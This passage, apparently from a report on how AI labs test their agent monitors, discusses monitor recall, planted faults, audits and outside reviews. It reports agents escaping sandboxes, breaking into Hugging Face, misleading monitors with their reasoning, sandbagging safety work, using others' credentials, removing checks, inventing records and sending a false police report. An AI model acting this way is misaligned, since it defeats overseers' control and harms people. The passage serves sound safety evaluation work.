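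The 30-minute figure depends on which escape it is measured from. OpenAI's technical report describes agents reaching the internet through Artifactory on 26 May, 8 July and the night of 9 July. An alert half an hour after the 8 July escape would have come about two days or more before the break-in on 11 July, so the replay probably counts from 9 July, more than six weeks after agents first got out. The new monitors might also have caught the May escape, but the 30-minute figure doesn't show whether they would have.

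A more serious problem with hindsight is that testing the improved monitors on this incident is like testing a model on its training data. OpenAI says that it used its investigation to improve the monitors' recall on the kinds of behaviour that occurred in the incident. If a developer tries 20 versions of a monitor, and each has an independent 10% chance of catching one particular incident in time by luck, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. OpenAI's improvements may well work on other incidents, but a replay of this one is poor evidence that they do.

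A replay also can't show how people would have responded to an alert. In June, people received an alert about agents in the same evaluation and let them carry on, and they might have done the same in July. Replaying a single incident doesn't measure how often the monitor raises false alarms either.

A better replay would test a monitor, with its settings fixed beforehand, on incidents that weren't used to design it and on harmless runs of the same tasks.

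Replays are more convincing when they compare two versions of the same monitor. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined an incident involving Anthropic's model Mythos 5. According to Diario TI, a monitor flagged about 1% of the agent's actions when it could see the agent's reasoning, and about 50% when it could not. This suggests that the agent's justifications for its actions had misled the monitor.

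Hindsight matters less here because both versions faced the same incident. The result also differs considerably from the modest benefit of reasoning in *ScopeJudge*, the test on security-testing agents. A developer could have the reviewer judge each action twice, with and without the reasoning, and send disagreements to a person. But the 50% comes from one incident, and the false-alarm rate without reasoning might be too high for everyday use.

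### The September escape

OpenAI's best evidence that its monitoring system works is an escape that the monitors caught during a training run in September. A model reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated by exploiting a mistake in the configuration of DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses. Business Today reports that the monitors flagged the escape within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing it three minutes later, while the run was still under way. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning on its most advanced models while it strengthened their containment.

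Unlike the July replay, this escape tested the monitor on an event nobody could have tuned it to, because it hadn't happened yet. It also tested the real response process, which the replay did not, and people acted on the alarm.

Still, one catch says little about recall. A monitor that catches only 5% of incidents would catch a single incident one time in 20, so one success in one attempt rules out only recalls below 5%, with 95% confidence. If a monitor catches all n incidents, the lower limit is

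0.05^(1/n)

This comes to 74% for 10 incidents and 90% for 30. The calculation requires a complete list of incidents, including those the monitor missed. A company often learns about missed incidents only from someone else, as OpenAI did when Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, or from a search of old logs, as in the Medicare case.

### Planting known faults

A developer who plants the unsafe cases knows how many there are. Suppose a developer creates 100 unsafe trajectories, using fake credentials and dummy servers so that they do no damage. It spreads them across all the places where its agents work and doesn't warn the people who review alarms. If 90 reach the monitor, 81 raise an alarm and staff stop 65 in time, the developer has measured every step of the chain described at the start of this section. The largest loss is at the last step, where 16 cases raised an alarm but staff didn't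 stop them in time.

With 100 plants, the 65% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way, and halving it would take 400 plants. The company should also spread the plants over nights and weekends, because a test on a Tuesday morning measures the response at its best.

OpenAI's technical report mentions two related measures: decoys that raise an alarm when an agent touches them, and automated probes that regularly check whether the company's controls still work. (These probes are test programs, unlike the activation probes in layer 0.) Regular tests matter because a configuration change can disconnect a monitor without anyone noticing. A planted case that raises no alarm would reveal this within a day if the company plants cases daily, or within a week if it plants them weekly.

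The main weakness of testing with invented faults is that a monitor can learn to catch the kinds of misconduct its developers imagine and miss the rest. In December, OpenAI described a partial remedy, in which *auditor agents* look for ways to make a model misbehave. An auditor changes the task or the environment, observes what the model does and adapts its next attempt. Auditors have found models using other people's credentials, removing validation checks that blocked their work, and inventing replacement records without telling the user. Because the model itself produces the misconduct, the log should be more realistic than one a person wrote. The company can then check whether its monitors would have detected the misconduct.

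The situation is still artificial, and the model may recognise this. In one OpenAI study, models that often reasoned about how they were being tested respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, which is the reverse of the usual worry that models behave better when they know they are being tested. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests were useful for comparing models even though they got the rate of misbehaviour wrong. Similarly, planted faults are probably more reliable for choosing between two monitors than for predicting what share of real misconduct either will catch.

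### Auditing what nobody flagged

To look for misses that nobody imagined, a company can take a random sample of trajectories that raised no alarm and read them carefully. If a share q of all unflagged trajectories are misses, the chance of finding none in a sample of n is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the largest q that is still plausible:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −3.0. If an auditor reads 50,000 trajectories and finds no misses, the company can be 95% confident that misses make up less than 3/50,000, or 0.006%, of the unflagged trajectories.

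A low miss share is weak evidence of high recall when unsafe cases are rare. At the company with 10 million trajectories, the monitor caught 9 unsafe ones. A miss share of 0.006% among the trajectories it cleared would mean it missed about 600 more. Its recall would be 1.5% in that case but 90% if it missed only one, and the audit is consistent with both.

The limit also assumes that the auditor recognises every miss. If the auditor recognises only 60% of them, the limit rises to 3/(0.6 × 50,000), or 0.01%, which allows 1,000 misses. A larger sample doesn't help if the auditor can't recognise a certain kind of misconduct at all, which is a real risk when the auditor is a language model similar to the monitor.

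Deliberately poor work may be the hardest misbehaviour for a monitor to recognise. An agent can do safety research badly on purpose without breaking any rule or accessing any forbidden resource, and its transcript can look like an honest failure. An auditor reading one transcript at a time would probably miss it too.

Comparing results across many tasks is more likely to reveal a problem. Suppose a model solves 70 of 100 ordinary research tasks but only 55 of 100 safety tasks that experts consider equally hard. The gap is about 2.2 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The safety tasks might still be harder than the experts thought, but the gap is a reason to investigate that no single transcript would have provided.

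Auditors can make a sample more useful by concentrating on risky activity. Suppose 100,000 of the 10 million trajectories involve a credential that the agent found for itself. If the company audits a random 50,000 of these, each miss in the group has a 50% chance of being in the sample. If the group contains five misses, the chance of overlooking all of them is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. So if the audit finds no misses, the company can be 95% confident that the group contains at most four. It still needs a smaller general sample, because this audit doesn't cover the other 9.9 million trajectories.

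The Hugging Face incident shows where risk can concentrate. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and OpenAI found that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up on the board as a solved one. Agents that did more reasoning on a task were also more likely to join the discussion. An auditor with limited time should start with long runs on tasks that may be impossible.

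OpenAI's random 5% check uses the language model in layer 1 to audit the probes, so it can reveal what the probes miss only if that model detects it. Finding what both miss requires a different check. OpenAI's October post separately lists audits of current internal traffic.

Random sampling is much weaker as the only form of monitoring, because a small sample can measure how common a frequent problem is but will usually miss a rare one. According to Diario TI's summary of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, the company reviewed some traffic only through a 0.2% sample, including the cybersecurity evaluations in which Claude models got into real systems without permission. At that rate, an unsafe trajectory has a 1 in 500 chance of being read. If 100 trajectories are unsafe, the chance of reading at least one is only 18%, and there would have to be about 1,500 for the chance to reach 95%.

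### Reviewing what the monitor did flag

Companies publish more about the alarms their monitors raise than about what the monitors miss. Google DeepMind used a prototype monitor to review about a million coding-agent tasks after the fact, then built on it to make a live monitor for its agent Gemini Spark. According to Diario TI, DeepMind found that most of the flagged events came from misunderstandings or excessive eagerness to finish the task, not from an intention to work against the company.

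An alert about an agent that misunderstood an instruction isn't necessarily a false alarm, because the misunderstanding can still do damage. In an example OpenAI gives from its internal use, a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent took this to include monitoring notifications and disabled security alerts. For the person deciding whether to step in, the disabled alerts matter more than the agent's reason. The reason becomes important later, when developers decide how to prevent a repeat.

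OpenAI first publicly described its internal monitoring in March 2026. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the system had reviewed tens of millions of trajectories and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity and none at the highest level. If the total was 20 million, that is one moderate alert per 20,000 trajectories, few enough for a small team to review easily. The lack of top-level alerts is hard to interpret, because it could mean either that nothing severe happened or that the monitor missed it.

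OpenAI said in March that it monitored 99.9% of its internal coding traffic. METR and Redwood Research, another outside safety group, later found that about 10% of the Codex traffic OpenAI meant to monitor may have gone unreviewed between May and July. The two figures cover different periods, so the March figure may have been right when OpenAI published it. But the gap between them is large. Out of every 10 million trajectories, 99.9% coverage leaves 10,000 unread, while 90% coverage leaves a million. Even 99.9% coverage of coding traffic would not have helped with the Hugging Face incident, which began in evaluations.

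### Letting outsiders check

It is difficult for a company to measure its own monitor's coverage, because its list of monitored traffic may omit the same systems that the monitor does. Outside reviewers can test coverage by running an agent in each place where staff use one and checking whether the run reaches the monitor. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood reviewed the version of OpenAI's system that preceded the October version. OpenAI says it has fixed most of the problems they found.

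Anthropic has had two such reviews, both by METR. David Rein spent three weeks in March testing part of the company's monitoring and found gaps in coverage, one of which Anthropic closed in less than 24 hours. He also found that very basic attempts at manipulation could fool the monitors. In October, METR reviewed Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that the risk was low mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of the safeguards. That conclusion would become less reassuring as models become more capable.

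METR also criticised the delay, since people at Anthropic reviewed flagged cases days after the event. The company's main system reads transcripts after the work is done, using models weaker than those it monitors. Anthropic says that this system covers most high-risk internal use, but Diario TI notes that the company publishes no percentages. In one incident, a model sent a false report to the Philadelphia police on 18 July, and Anthropic discovered it 72 days later, on 28 September, too late to help the officers who had received it. Diario TI found no published outside review of Google DeepMind's system.

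monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, propose putting independent evaluators inside the developer to test specific claims. One claim is that monitors run wherever the company uses its models internally. Another is that they would detect a *rogue internal deployment*, in which an AI system runs inside the company outside its control. A third is that the monitors themselves deserve trust, which isn't obvious when a developer builds them from its own internal models. The proposal leaves out sandboxes and other ways of containing damage, so a company could pass on all three claims and still fail to stop an agent in time.

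Outsiders also depend on the company for access and permission to publish. In the METR reviews at OpenAI and Anthropic, the company could remove anything it considered confidential before publication. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed list of a monitor's gaps would help anyone trying to evade it. But the reviewers could plant 100 unsafe cases and publish how many reached the monitor, how many raised an alarm and how many the staff stopped in time, without revealing how the monitor works.
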